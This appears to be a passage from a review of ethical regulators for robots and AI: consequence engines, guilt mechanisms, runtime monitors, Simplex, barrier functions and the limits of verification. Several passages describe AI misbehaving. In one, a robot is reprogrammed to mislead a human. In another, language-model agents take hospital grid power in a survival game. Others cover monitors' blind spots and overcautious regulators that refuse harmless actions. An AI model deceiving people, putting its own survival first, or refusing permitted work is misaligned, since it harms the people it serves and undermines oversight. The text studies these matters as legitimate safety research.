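*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes a later design with a partial remedy. The robot enforces the best action only if it scores at least 0.2 more than the next best, on a scale where a person's safety runs from 0 to 1. Vanderelst and Winfield added this margin so that noise in the scores would not make the robot switch back and forth. They did not test it with two people in danger, and read literally it could make matters worse, because two equally good rescues would not differ by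 0.2 and the robot would enforce neither and carry on with its errand. A margin in favour of the rescue already under way would avoid this, but it would amount to a written rule that the robot should finish what it has started.

The same paper extended the approach to orders. Vanderelst and Winfield used two NAO robots, which are humanoids about 60 centimetres tall, with one again standing in for a person. They ran the same code in four situations:

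- With no order and nobody in danger, the robot avoided a dangerous spot that its original goal would have taken it to.
- When the "person" ordered it to the dangerous spot, it went.
- When the "person" walked towards danger, the robot intercepted her, although this took it closer to the danger than she was.
- When it had an order to go elsewhere and she walked towards danger, it disobeyed, stopped her, and then carried out the order.

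The robot ranked the safety of the "person" above obedience, and obedience above its own safety, as Asimov's laws require. It walked at about 8 centimetres a second and the "person" at about 3, which made interception much easier than it would be with a real adult.

### The shell game

In a shell game, a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and invites someone to bet on which. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) imagined a player whose robot assistant can see through the cups and points to the right one. They built a simple version with two NAO robots and two large buttons on the floor. One robot played the human, who did not know which button would win, and the other played the assistant, which did.

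About once a second, the assistant estimated from the human's direction of movement which button she was approaching. It then simulated five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, and pointing at either button. It scored the predicted result for the human, and separately for itself, with the formula

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(d − t)))

Here d is the predicted final distance from the wrong button, in metres. The constant t, set to 0.25, is the distance at which the score is one half, and b, set to 10, determines how sharply the score changes around that distance. At the wrong button, d is 0 and the score is 1 / (1 + e^2.5), or about 0.08. A metre away, it is 1 / (1 + e^−7.5), or about 0.999. The score is therefore close to 0 ("lost") or 1 ("won") except at distances near t.

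Suppose the buttons are a metre apart and the human heads for the wrong one. If the assistant does nothing, she reaches it and scores 0.08. If it points at the correct button, she scores 0.999, because the simulation assumes she always goes where the assistant points. The assistant intervenes when its best and worst options differ by more than 0.2, so it points. If she is already heading for the correct button, she scores 0.999 without help, and the assistant does nothing.

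Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the one line of code that turns the two scores into a value for each action:

| Version | Value of an action | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | The human's score | Pointed out the correct button when she approached the wrong one |
| Competitive | Its own score | Walked to the correct button itself, whatever she did |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's score | Pointed to the wrong button when she approached the correct one |

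The aggressive version uses the same predictions as the helpful one. When the human heads for the correct button, doing nothing is now worth −0.999 and pointing at the wrong button is worth −0.08. The second number is higher, so the assistant misleads her, even though it gains nothing by doing so.

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that building ethical robots necessarily makes it easier to build unethical ones. The experiment supports this in one respect, because the hard part of the design, predicting what a person will do and what would be bad for her, works equally well for either purpose. A regulator without a model of people is less useful to a wrongdoer. For example, removing the force limit from a robot's arm makes the arm stronger but doesn't teach anyone how to deceive the robot's owner.

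However, a programmer made the change, and nothing in the experiment caused the robot to alter its own values, so it is not evidence that an ethical robot will become harmful on its own. The human was played by another robot, programmed to follow every gesture, whereas most people would stop trusting the assistant after losing once or twice. Anyone able to edit that line could also program a harmful robot from scratch, though with more work. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots confirm their ethical rules with a secure server, but doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and looked to legislation instead.

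### Guilt as a number

A machine can correct its behaviour after acting, based on what happened. The best-known mechanism for this is the ethical adaptor, which Arkin developed with Patrick Ulam and published in 2009 as a companion to the ethical governor. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe how the adaptor gives an armed drone a variable called guilt. They stress that guilt here is only a number that changes the drone's behaviour, and that the drone feels nothing.

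Before the drone fires, the governor estimates the collateral damage. Afterwards, the drone assesses the real damage from its sensors and from reports by people on the ground. If the real damage exceeds the estimate by more than a set amount, the adaptor adds to the drone's guilt. Criticism from a human operator can also increase it. The formula, adapted from a psychological model of guilt in people, is

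guilt = a(β − θ), where β = Σ σₖβₖ + τ

The four quantities βₖ measure friendly casualties, civilian casualties, civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance justifies, and damage to buildings beyond what that importance justifies. Each has a weight σₖ. The operator supplies τ, and θ is a threshold fixed for each robot at the start of a mission. The factor a lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for more important missions.

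In one simulated mission, the drone bombs an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians. The bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The adaptor calculates

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

This exceeds the limit for large bombs, so the adaptor disables them and the drone continues with missiles. Its next attack also kills civilians unexpectedly. Guilt reaches the maximum of 100, and the adaptor disables every weapon, so the drone can only perform tasks such as reconnaissance. Guilt cannot fall during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor. The design also includes a review after the mission, which could turn the causes of guilt into new prohibitions, but Arkin's group had not built that part.

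Of the 57.75 points, 1.5 come from the two deaths as such, 37.5 from the excess over what the mission allowed, and 18.75 from the building. The comparison of damage would not have triggered any guilt if the drone had predicted the same deaths correctly and the target had been important enough to justify them. On a mission of high importance the factor is 0.5, and the same attack would produce 38.5 points. A single friendly casualty has infinite weight and brings guilt to its maximum at once. Arkin and colleagues chose all these numbers arbitrarily to show that the mechanism runs, so they are not evidence of what weights a real system would use.

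But the trigger is part of the design, and it makes the adaptor respond mainly to harm the drone did not predict. That is sensible if the purpose is to limit a drone whose predictions have proved unreliable, since smaller weapons reduce the harm a wrong prediction can cause. It is further from what people usually mean by guilt, because someone who kills two bystanders knowingly is no less guilty than someone who kills them by mistake. The adaptor also takes away the bombs without correcting the software that failed to predict the first two deaths, and that software still predicts the damage from the missiles.

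In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hopes to extend the work to compassion and remorse in robots that look after children or old people. Taking away capabilities from these robots would need more caution, because a robot that bruised a woman while lifting her might lose permission to lift and then be unable to help her out of the bath.

### Adding up deviations

*Mechanical Conscience*, the 2026 proposal to judge a whole course of behaviour, also uses the word guilt, but calculates it differently. Each norm i has a function φᵢ, which is zero or positive when the machine complies and negative when it does not. The more serious the violation, the lower the value. With a weight αᵢ for each norm, the machine's deviation at one moment is

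Ψ = Σ αᵢ max(0, −φᵢ)

This is zero when the machine satisfies every norm. A filter between the policy and the motors then replaces the policy's action u₀ with the action u that minimises

‖u − u₀‖² + ηΨ(u)

The first term keeps the machine close to what it was going to do, and the second penalises violations. The constant η sets the balance between them. Suppose the care robot is about to move at 1 metre a second where the limit is 0.6, and the norm has a weight of 1. If η is 0.4, the filter slows the robot to 0.8, which still breaks the limit. The robot slows to 0.6 only when η reaches 0.8. So this filter does not necessarily enforce a rule, unlike Arkin's governor, which blocks an action outright.

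Mechanical guilt is the running total of the deviations:

G = Σ γᵗΨₜ

In this formula, t counts time steps from the start, and γ is a discount factor, at most 1. A related formula for planning adds up the expected rewards of a future course of action and subtracts β times the expected deviations, where β expresses how much the norms matter compared with the task. *Mechanical Conscience* also adds a penalty when the machine cannot determine whether an action is acceptable.

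The running total is of limited use. An action that satisfies every norm adds zero, so forty acceptable reminders about tablets still add up to zero. To catch them, someone would have to write a norm that counts earlier reminders, and an ordinary check on single actions could apply that norm too. The total does catch an accumulation of small violations, but the discount gives later ones less weight. If γ is 0.99, a violation at step 100 counts for little more than a third of the same violation at the start, whereas a supervisor would usually care more about recent conduct. The filter also does not use the total. Guilt here is a figure for human overseers to read, whereas Arkin's drone loses weapons as its guilt rises.

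The main test put four simulated agents in a shared space and sent each to its own destination, so that their paths crossed. It compared different sets of norms over 200 runs:

| Norms in the filter | Time steps with a near-collision | Tasks completed | Guilt (no filter = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 96.4% | 1.00 |
| Each agent's own conduct | 17.9% | 95.8% | 0.92 |
| Also distance between pairs | 3.1% | 92.2% | 0.18 |
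| Also deadlock in the whole group | 2.4% | 91.5% | 0.13 |

Norms about each agent's own conduct made almost no difference, because no agent was doing anything wrong by itself. Nearly all the improvement came from adding a norm about the distance between agents, which suggests that certifying robots one at a time can miss problems that arise between them. The result supports choosing the right norms, but it isn't evidence for the running total, which was only reported in the test. The test included no comparison with other regulators and no physical robot.

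### Copying people and groups

Some researchers have looked to human self-control for a better model of correction. *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (Muraven, 2017) starts from a feedback loop like that of a thermostat. The agent compares its current state with a goal, acts to reduce the difference, and compares again. People have many such loops, arranged in a hierarchy. For example, a general need for company leads to the goal of making a friend, which leads to sending someone a message.

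Muraven argues that conflict between these goals keeps people balanced. Emotions indicate whether progress towards each goal is fast enough. People also tire of suppressing their other goals, so they eventually stop working, or playing video games, and do something else. Muraven wants to build this fatigue into machines so that they don't pursue one goal single-mindedly. The care robot would press the woman about her tablets for a while, but its goal of leaving her in peace would grow harder to suppress, and it would stop reminding her.

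Fatigue would also weaken good restraint over time, such as when the robot keeps its camera off in the bathroom by suppressing its goal of checking on her health. Muraven says some goals should resist change, but a designer would then have to decide which ones, which brings back the problem of writing the right rules. Muraven also expects that a badly specified goal "will be corrected in the long run" by the others. That depends on the other goals being right, and it leaves open what happens in the short run. The paper is a conceptual proposal, and Muraven did not build or test the system.

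In other proposals, the correction comes from a group. *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems* (Pitt and Mertzani, 2024) divides a system into a regulator, which sets a policy, and a population of agents, which are subject to the policy and can express an opinion about it. In a care home, for example, a controller might set the temperature of the day room and the residents might tell it what they think. The controller must be able to affect the residents, and their complaints must be able to change what the controller does.

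Each agent forms its opinion by listening to one of four "voices": its own experience, experts, its social contacts, or the wider community. If following a voice moves the policy in the direction the agent wants, the agent gives that voice more weight in future. Otherwise it gives it less. The regulator learns as well, by a standard method called Q-learning. It keeps a value Q(s, a) for choosing rule a when the group's combined opinion is s, and updates this value after every choice:

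Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The reward r reflects how satisfied the group is. The expression after it is the value of the best rule available in the next situation s′, discounted by γ. The learning rate α determines how much one experience changes the estimate. The regulator gradually learns to select rules that keep the group satisfied for longer.

In simulations for *Requisite Social Influence in Self-Regulated Systems*, Mertzani and Pitt (2024) found that a self-regulated system remained stable when the regulator learned and the agents learned to follow either the experts or the community. When each agent followed whoever served its own short-term satisfaction, opinions scattered and the regulator got no clear signal.

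Pitt and Mertzani see this as a step towards ethical regulators, but a system can be stable without being ethical. For example, the temperature in a day room can settle at a level that suits nine residents and makes the tenth ill. The simulated experts also all agreed with one another, whereas real experts rarely agree on ethical questions.

### The first harm

A regulator that learns only from harm cannot adjust until some harm has occurred. Arkin's drone killed civilians in two attacks before it lost all its weapons. It also relied on soldiers on the ground to report the deaths. Without their reports, it would have registered only the damaged building, and the first attack would have added 18.75 points of guilt instead of 57.75.

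A recent experiment with language models gives an idea of how much harm such a mechanism allows. Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, put four copies of a model in a simulated game where each had to survive 13 turns and used one unit of power per turn. The agents could draw power from a shared battery or take 10 units at a time from a grid. Their instructions included a warning that the grid supplied hospitals and homes. When an agent used the grid, its guilt variable rose. If the variable was above a certain level, the agent's next input included a sentence telling it that it felt strong guilt and wanted to put things right.

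When power was scarce, this cut the rate of violations from 69 to 15 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and from 60 to 13 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Mohammadi and Yavari also tried putting the moral and emotional instructions in the prompt from the start. They call this far less effective, but their figures are more mixed. For Qwen under scarcity, the average number of violations per game was 20.8 with the prompt alone, 6.9 with guilt, and 3.9 when the agent also kept a memory of its guilt. For Gemini with plenty of power, the prompt alone did best, with 2.7 violations, compared with 4.8 for guilt and 3.9 for guilt with memory. Guilt with memory beat the prompt in five of the six combinations of model and scarcity, but guilt without memory had a clear advantage in only one.

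The most revealing figure is probably the 3.9 violations, which varied very little between games and comes to about one for each of the four agents. An agent's fair share of the battery was 2.5 units, and taking from the grid once gave it four times what it needed. Guilt may therefore have stopped agents from offending again only after they had lost most of their reason to. The experiment doesn't show how well guilt works when the temptation persists. The game also defined in advance which action was wrong, an advantage a care robot would not have.

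### When the prediction is wrong

Prediction avoids the first harm only if the simulation is accurate. In the NAO experiments, the ethical robot assumed that the "person" would walk in a straight line and stop within half a metre of the robot. Both assumptions were true because the experimenters had programmed the "person" that way, but a frail woman startled by a robot in her path might instead step backwards and fall.

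Newer robots often use a simulation learned from data, called a world model, instead of one written by programmers. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, describes two ways in which a world model's errors grow. First, each predicted step builds on the one before, so small mistakes accumulate. Second, choosing the action with the highest predicted score favours overestimates. If a robot simulates a hundred actions and all the predictions are slightly wrong, the highest score is likely to be too high.

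A world model can also leave out something important, because it usually compresses camera images into a short summary before predicting anything. If the summary omits a wet floor, a safe corridor and a slippery one look identical, and a regulator that relies on the summary must allow both or refuse both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three designs on a navigation task. The design that refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals had a separate component that learned its own summary from examples labelled safe or unsafe.

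Cao and Bansal (2026) show in *When World Models Lie* that safety filters can fail when the world changes after training. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives by a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car travelled 1.5 times as fast as before. Several existing safety filters let it hit an obstacle. One of these filters was meant to detect unreliable predictions by comparing several versions of the model, and to act more cautiously when their predictions differed. The predictions hardly differed, because all the versions had been trained on the same drives and made the same errors.

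Cao and Bansal's remedy is a filter that accounts for the model's prediction errors. At each step, the filter measures the gap between the state the model predicted and the state the camera shows. It uses recent gaps to set a radius around the next prediction, and judges the proposed action by the most dangerous state within that radius. If that state is safe enough, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a backup policy takes over. In the slippery zone, larger gaps widened the radius, and the backup policy steered the car away in time.

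Arkin's adaptor also compares a prediction with an outcome, but only after a weapon has fired. Cao and Bansal's filter makes the comparison at every step, and nearly all of those steps are harmless, so it can detect errors in its model before anyone gets hurt. However, it needs enough room to respond after detecting an error. The car began to slip while it could still turn, but if the slippery zone had started just in front of the obstacle, the first large error might have come too late to help.

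## What can be proved about a built-in regulator, and what cannot?

Testing shows how a regulator behaves only in the situations tested. Winfield's robot never failed with one person in danger, but often saved nobody when there were two. Formal verification aims to cover all situations. An engineer writes a required behaviour as a logical formula, then uses a proof or an exhaustive search to determine whether the system always satisfies it. The result is mathematically certain, but it applies only to the behaviour in the formula and to the system and surroundings as the engineer described them.

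Model checking is a common form of exhaustive search. Software follows every sequence of steps the system could take and displays any that breaks the formula, so the engineer can see what went wrong. The search has to end, so engineers usually have to simplify their model of the world first.

### Checking a robot's ethical choices

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applied model checking to the consequence engine, the simulation that Winfield's robots used to choose between actions. Because the physical robots could be in infinitely many positions, Dennis and colleagues rewrote the engine in Java and gave it a much smaller world. Their checker ran the new program itself along every possible path, so the results hold for that program, not just for a description of it. They do not necessarily hold for the original robots' program, which combined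 its scores differently.

The world was a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. The robot and two people started along one side. In each step the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each person had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. The robot chose its moves as follows:

1. The engine simulated each possible move and scored the result for the people and for the robot, with 0 for no harm, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.
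2. It kept the moves with the lowest total for the people.
3. Among those, it kept the moves with the lowest total for the robot.
4. From whatever remained, the robot took the move that ended closest to its goal.

Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that nobody falls into the hole, because someone can fall in when the hole lies between her and the robot, and the robot cannot reach her without falling in itself. They proved a weaker statement for each of the two people: if the robot believes that she is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, it never comes to believe that she has fallen in.

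They then used a second tool to calculate probabilities. One person never fell, but the other fell with a probability of 0.71875. The robot always moved first to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, and from there the hole blocked its way to her. The weaker statement is still true of her because its condition about a safe path excludes the runs in which she falls. Dennis and colleagues reasonably attribute the high figure to their crude grid, but someone who read only the theorem would not guess that she falls almost three times in four.

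They also checked the engine in isolation. They gave it four unnamed actions and let each have any combination of four outcomes (a fall into the hole or a collision, for either the person or the robot), which makes 65,536 cases. In every case, the engine chose an action that put the person in the hole only if all the other actions did too. It chose an action that put the robot in the hole only if every other action put the person or the robot in the hole or led to a collision for the person.

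So the engine would let the robot fall into the hole to spare a person even a gentle collision. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language gives no way to treat a very bad outcome for the robot as worse than a mild one for a person. The proof confirms that the engine has the priorities its designers gave it, including this one.

The proofs also assume that the engine's predictions are right, that an outcome is equally bad in every context, and that people have already settled the priorities. The engine looks only one action ahead, so it cannot detect that a harmless move leads to a position where every further move does harm. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) explains that rule-based methods suit verification because the ethical theory is fixed before anyone uses the machine. It adds that software can contain general ethical guidelines only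 in a reduced form, as it does here, where "harm" means two events on a grid.

Earlier work by Dennis and Fisher on autonomous vehicles has a similar limit. They proved that their software never carries out a plan identified as unethical unless every available plan is, in which case it picks the least unethical one. According to Charisi and colleagues, separate components have to identify for the software which actions violate which principles. If those components miss a violation, the software can carry out an unethical plan without contradicting the theorem.

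One way to check the priorities themselves is the "ethical Turing test", which *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes in its review of earlier work. The test compares the machine's choice in a dilemma with the choice an ethicist would make. This could expose a bad priority, whereas a proof would only confirm that the machine follows it. But like any test, it covers only the cases someone thought to include.

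### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Verification happens before the machine starts operating, and runtime enforcement is done during operation by a component called a monitor. There are some rules that no monitor can enforce, however well it is built.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that can only halt a system. He called one complete course of a system's behaviour an execution (a "run" below), and showed that a halting monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

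- **The rule judges each run by itself.** Whether one run is acceptable does not depend on what happens in others.
- **Nothing later can excuse a violation.** If a partial run breaks the rule, so does every continuation of it.
- **Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.** The monitor never has to wait for ever to find out.

Rules that meet these conditions, such as "never film in the bathroom", have the form "this never happens". Computer scientists call them safety properties, although they need not concern physical safety.

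*Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) recounts how Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker extended the result to monitors that can also insert and suppress actions. Such a monitor can hold actions back until the run as a whole would be acceptable, then release them. It can enforce every safety property and some rules that require something to happen eventually, such as a rule that a customer who pays for a service must receive it. A monitor that can only halt the run cannot guarantee this, since the seller might stop after taking the money, but one that edits actions can hold the payment until the service is ready.

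Three rules for a care robot show the difference:

| Rule | Monitor that can only halt the robot | Monitor that can also insert and suppress actions |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter the room | Enforces it, by stopping the robot before the door | Enforces it, and can send the robot elsewhere |
| After a fall, always eventually call for help | Cannot enforce it, because the robot might still call later | Enforces it by making the call |
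| Treat patients alike | Cannot enforce it exactly, because it depends on several runs | Cannot enforce it exactly by judging each run alone |

The rule about calling for help has no deadline, so a call after three days would satisfy it. Adding a two-minute limit makes it a safety property, because two minutes must never pass without a call. A halting monitor still cannot enforce it. Schneider points out that a monitor can stop a program but not the passage of time, so halting the robot would only prevent the call. The SLEEC enforcer can handle this case because it issues duties.

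The extension to inserting and suppressing actions concerned software, and a monitor has less control over a robot. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) divides actions into those a monitor can both insert and block, only insert, only block, or only observe. A care robot's monitor can start and stop the wheels. If opening the medicine cabinet takes a nurse's code, the monitor may be able to stop the robot from opening it but not open it itself. It can only observe the woman falling. Delay is also a problem, because a monitor can hold a payment for an hour without harm, but not the motion needed to catch her.

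Schneider also assumed that the monitor sees every relevant action and that the system cannot tamper with the monitor. A rule against sending out video can fail if the monitor misses any of the ways the robot can send data, and he warns that some of these may be buried deep in the system.

### Treating patients alike

Suppose a robot gives Mrs A her painkiller ten minutes after she asks. That run alone cannot show whether this was fair, because fairness depends on how long Mrs B waited, or would have waited, in the same condition. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys rules like this, which compare several runs. Many privacy rules are also of this kind, because whether a robot's behaviour gives away a patient's secret depends on how it would have behaved if the secret had been different.

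Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties*, studied how a monitor could enforce hyperproperties. If a fixed number of runs take place side by side, the monitor can compare them as they unfold, and they give a method that works for a large class of rules. If the runs come one after another, with no limit on how many, they prove that no general method exists. This is because a finished run cannot be changed. The way the robot treated its first patient limits what it may do for every later one, so the monitor needs a plan that would still be fair whichever patients arrive. They offer methods for easier versions of the problem, such as guaranteeing only the rest of the current run.

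A care robot usually visits patients one after another, which is the hard case. Coenen and colleagues use the example of contract signing, where fairness forbids two runs that have identical inputs up to the moment when one party gets a signed contract and the other does not. But two patients never produce identical readings, so someone also has to decide which differences between them matter, and no method solves that problem.

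Designers can replace the rule with a stricter one that a simple monitor can enforce. Schneider notes that mechanisms that prevent information leaks work this way. Requiring the robot to visit rooms in numerical order stops it from favouring anyone by changing the order, but also from going first to the patient in most pain.

Another option is to treat fairness as a running total within one long run. *Fairness Shields* (2024) does this for rules that compare the rates at which two groups receive something. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, propose a gentler method, which sometimes reverses a decision and does so more often as the total becomes more lopsided. In one version, the probability of reversing a decision that would add to the imbalance is

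α|μ − κ|^β

Here μ is the share of past decisions that went one way, κ is the target share, and α and β set the strength of the correction. Their example is advertising, but a robot that repeatedly chooses which of two residents to serve first could use the same formula. With a target of one half, α = 3 and β = 2, the monitor reverses 12 per cent of further decisions to serve the louder resident first if she has been served first 70 per cent of the time. If she has been served first 90 per cent of the time, it reverses 48 per cent.

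Cano and colleagues prove that a suitable formula keeps the share within a tolerated range with high probability, and brings it into a narrower range in the long run. The result depends heavily on the formula. With the settings above, a robot that would otherwise put the louder resident first 80 per cent of the time still does so about 70 per cent of the time, because the correction weakens as the share approaches one half. A steeper curve would lower her share further but would reverse more decisions. A more serious problem is that the method equalises only how often each resident is put first. If the louder resident is loud because she is in pain, an equal share may be unfair.

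### A simple backup for a complicated controller

Nobody can yet fully verify most learned or highly optimised controllers. Engineers can avoid having to do so by pairing such a controller with a simple one, in a design called the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller normally drives the machine, and a simpler backup can keep it safe, perhaps with lower performance. A decision module monitors the machine's state and the proposed actions, switches to the backup when an action might lead to danger, and switches back later. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The Boeing 777 uses a related idea, with a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the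 older 747.

The proof then has to cover only the backup and the decision module. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the terms used in the proof. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit. It is recoverable if the backup, taking over at that moment, would keep the machine in recoverable states from then on. A robot heading at full speed towards a wall one centimetre away is in an admissible state, since it has not hit anything, but not a recoverable one. The decision module must therefore switch to the backup while the machine is still in a recoverable state, with some margin for the time until its next check.

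The guarantee also depends on the computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the backup and the decision module must both run correctly in every control cycle. If a fault in the operating system crashes either of them, the machine is no longer safe, even if their logic has been proved correct.

In some versions, even the backup doesn't have to be proved safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks while the machine is running. In a case study, neural networks controlled groups of simulated F-16s and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the general method, in which the system stores the most recent trajectory it has calculated to be safe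 and can return to it at any time. This allows a much more capable backup, but the calculation has to finish in time and still relies on a model of how the machine moves.

### Stopping before a person

Suppose a robot moves at speed v towards someone standing still. After its regulator orders it to brake, a delay passes before the brakes act, and the robot then slows down at a constant rate a. The gap it needs is

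v × delay + v² / (2a)

The robot's stopping distance is the distance it covers during the delay plus its braking distance. At 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 metres. Under these assumptions, a decision module that switches to braking before the gap falls below 0.7 metres provably prevents a collision.

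A control barrier function expresses the same idea in a more general form. Engineers define a function h of the machine's state x, and count the state as safe when h(x) ≥ 0. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) gives the property they need to prove, called forward invariance: if the machine starts in the safe set, it stays there. For the robot, h can be the actual gap minus the braking distance. A common condition that guarantees forward invariance is

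dh/dt ≥ −γh

In this condition, dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and γ is a positive constant. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, it must fall ever more slowly, and at zero it must not fall at all.

If γ is 2 and the delay is left out for simplicity, the robot travelling at 2 metres a second may hold its speed but not accelerate when the gap is 1.5 metres. If it is still going that fast at 0.9 metres, it must brake at 2.4 metres per second squared, and at 0.5 metres it must brake at the full 4. A simple switch would not override the main controller until the last moment and would then brake hard, which might frighten a frail woman even if the robot never touched her.

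A regulator can apply the barrier condition by finding the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed. The condition is a strict limit, unlike the penalty in the *Mechanical Conscience* filter. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows how to combine such a limit with a performance goal in one calculation. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) surveys applications to robots and other systems.

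Now suppose the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 2 metres per second squared. It needs 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 metres to stop. The regulator still uses a stopping distance of 0.7 metres, so it brakes too late, and the robot hits the person at about 1.4 metres per second, or 70 per cent of its original speed. The proof is still valid, but it assumes a dry floor, so it does not guarantee that the robot will stop in time on a wet one.

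The person might also move. If she walks towards the robot at 1 metre a second, she covers 0.6 metres in the time the robot takes to stop on a dry floor, so the gap has to be 1.3 metres. Rueß (2022), in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, notes more generally that no model matches the real world completely. He adds that current safety engineering deals with deterministic systems in well-defined surroundings, and usually counts on a human operator as the last resort. A care robot in someone's flat meets neither condition.

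A proof can allow for some error in the model. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* proves that a disturbed system can still stay within a set somewhat larger than the safe one, so the robot might come closer than intended, but only by a limited amount. Engineers can also assume that the floor is always wet. Both approaches need a limit on how wrong the model can be, and that limit comes from measurement or judgement.

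These guarantees, which concern distance, speed and force, are probably the strongest available for built-in regulators. Nobody has defined a function h for dignity. Designers can prove that the robot respects a proxy for dignity, such as a minimum distance from a patient who is undressing, but they cannot prove that the proxy is a good one.

### Questions that no program can always answer

Some limits would remain even with a perfect model of the world. The best known involves the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually finish or run for ever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer this question correctly in every case.

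To prove this, suppose a program A could always answer the question. We could then build a second program, A′, that takes any program B as input and uses A to find out whether B finishes when given its own code. If B would finish, A′ enters an endless loop; otherwise, A′ stops. When A′ is given its own code, it therefore loops forever if it finishes and stops if it does not. Both cases are contradictory, so A cannot exist.

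Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends this to almost any question about what programs do. Unless the answer is the same for every program, no method can answer the question correctly for all programs. For example, no method can determine for every program whether it will ever order a robot to hit someone.

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, turn the result into a moral dilemma. An engineer who may be a reformed villain delivers software for a railway switch, along with the full source code. A robot must detain her if the software could ever send a train towards workers on the track, and release her otherwise. The code determines the right answer and the robot has all the information, but no program can find the right answer for every piece of software she might deliver.

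Englert and colleagues show that the difficulty remains even if the engineer promises that her software always finishes quickly, which rules out endless loops. For any program B, she could write switch software that accepts an input of any length n, simulates the first n steps of B, and directs the train at the workers only if B finishes within those steps. This software always finishes quickly, but some input makes it dangerous if and only if B would eventually finish. A robot that could judge the switch software could therefore also solve the halting problem.

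Englert and colleagues conclude that any computer-controlled robot must fail in some cases to recognise the moral choice, though they concede that such cases might be rare and artificial. Their theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite. This makes little practical difference, because even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, far too many to check one by one.

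A better reply is that a built-in regulator seldom receives arbitrary programs from a possible enemy, as this robot does. It checks the next action of one machine, which its designers know. The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, such as those Dennis and colleagues produced for their engine.

### Refusing what nobody has proved safe

Even a regulator that must judge unfamiliar software need not judge all of it correctly. It can accept the programs that someone has shown to be safe and refuse the rest, including some that are harmless. Schneider describes proof-carrying code, in which a program's supplier includes a proof that the receiving computer checks before running the program. Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one can be very hard. Englert and colleagues themselves recommend that the law require manufacturers of intelligent machines to supply a specification,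 the software, and a proof that a computer can check.

The option to refuse would solve the railway's problem, because the railway could decline to install any switch software that came without a proof. It would not solve the robot's problem, because an honest engineer who could not supply a proof would stay in custody, which Englert and colleagues count as a moral failure. They also worry that governments might misuse the theorem to excuse a killing by an autonomous weapon as a provably unavoidable exception. The option to refuse weakens that excuse, because a weapon can hold its fire when nobody has shown that an attack is lawful.

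A regulator makes a system less useful when it refuses harmless actions. Schneider observes that a monitor can always enforce a stricter rule than the one people wanted, but the stricter rule may forbid harmless behaviour. In the extreme case it forbids everything, which would prevent a robot from making prohibited movements by preventing it from moving at all. Milder forms of this problem appear in the Simplex architecture. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that some switching rules become overcautious when the proofs behind them cover only a small region, so the backup takes over unnecessarily.

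How much this matters depends on the task. A robot that always assumes a wet floor must slow from 2 metres a second to about 1.5 when it is 0.7 metres from someone. It arrives a moment later, and hardly anyone would object. But if the woman has fallen and the robot could lift her, a strict regulator would block the lift, because nobody can prove that lifting a frail person from the floor is safe. She would then lie there until a nurse came.

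### Requisite variety

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), described a related limit in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His law of requisite variety concerns how many responses a regulator needs. Suppose that 12 disturbances can strike a system, that the regulator has three responses, and that, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each outcome can then result from at most three disturbances, one for each response, so there must be at least 12 / 3 = 4 different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, the regulator needs 12 responses.

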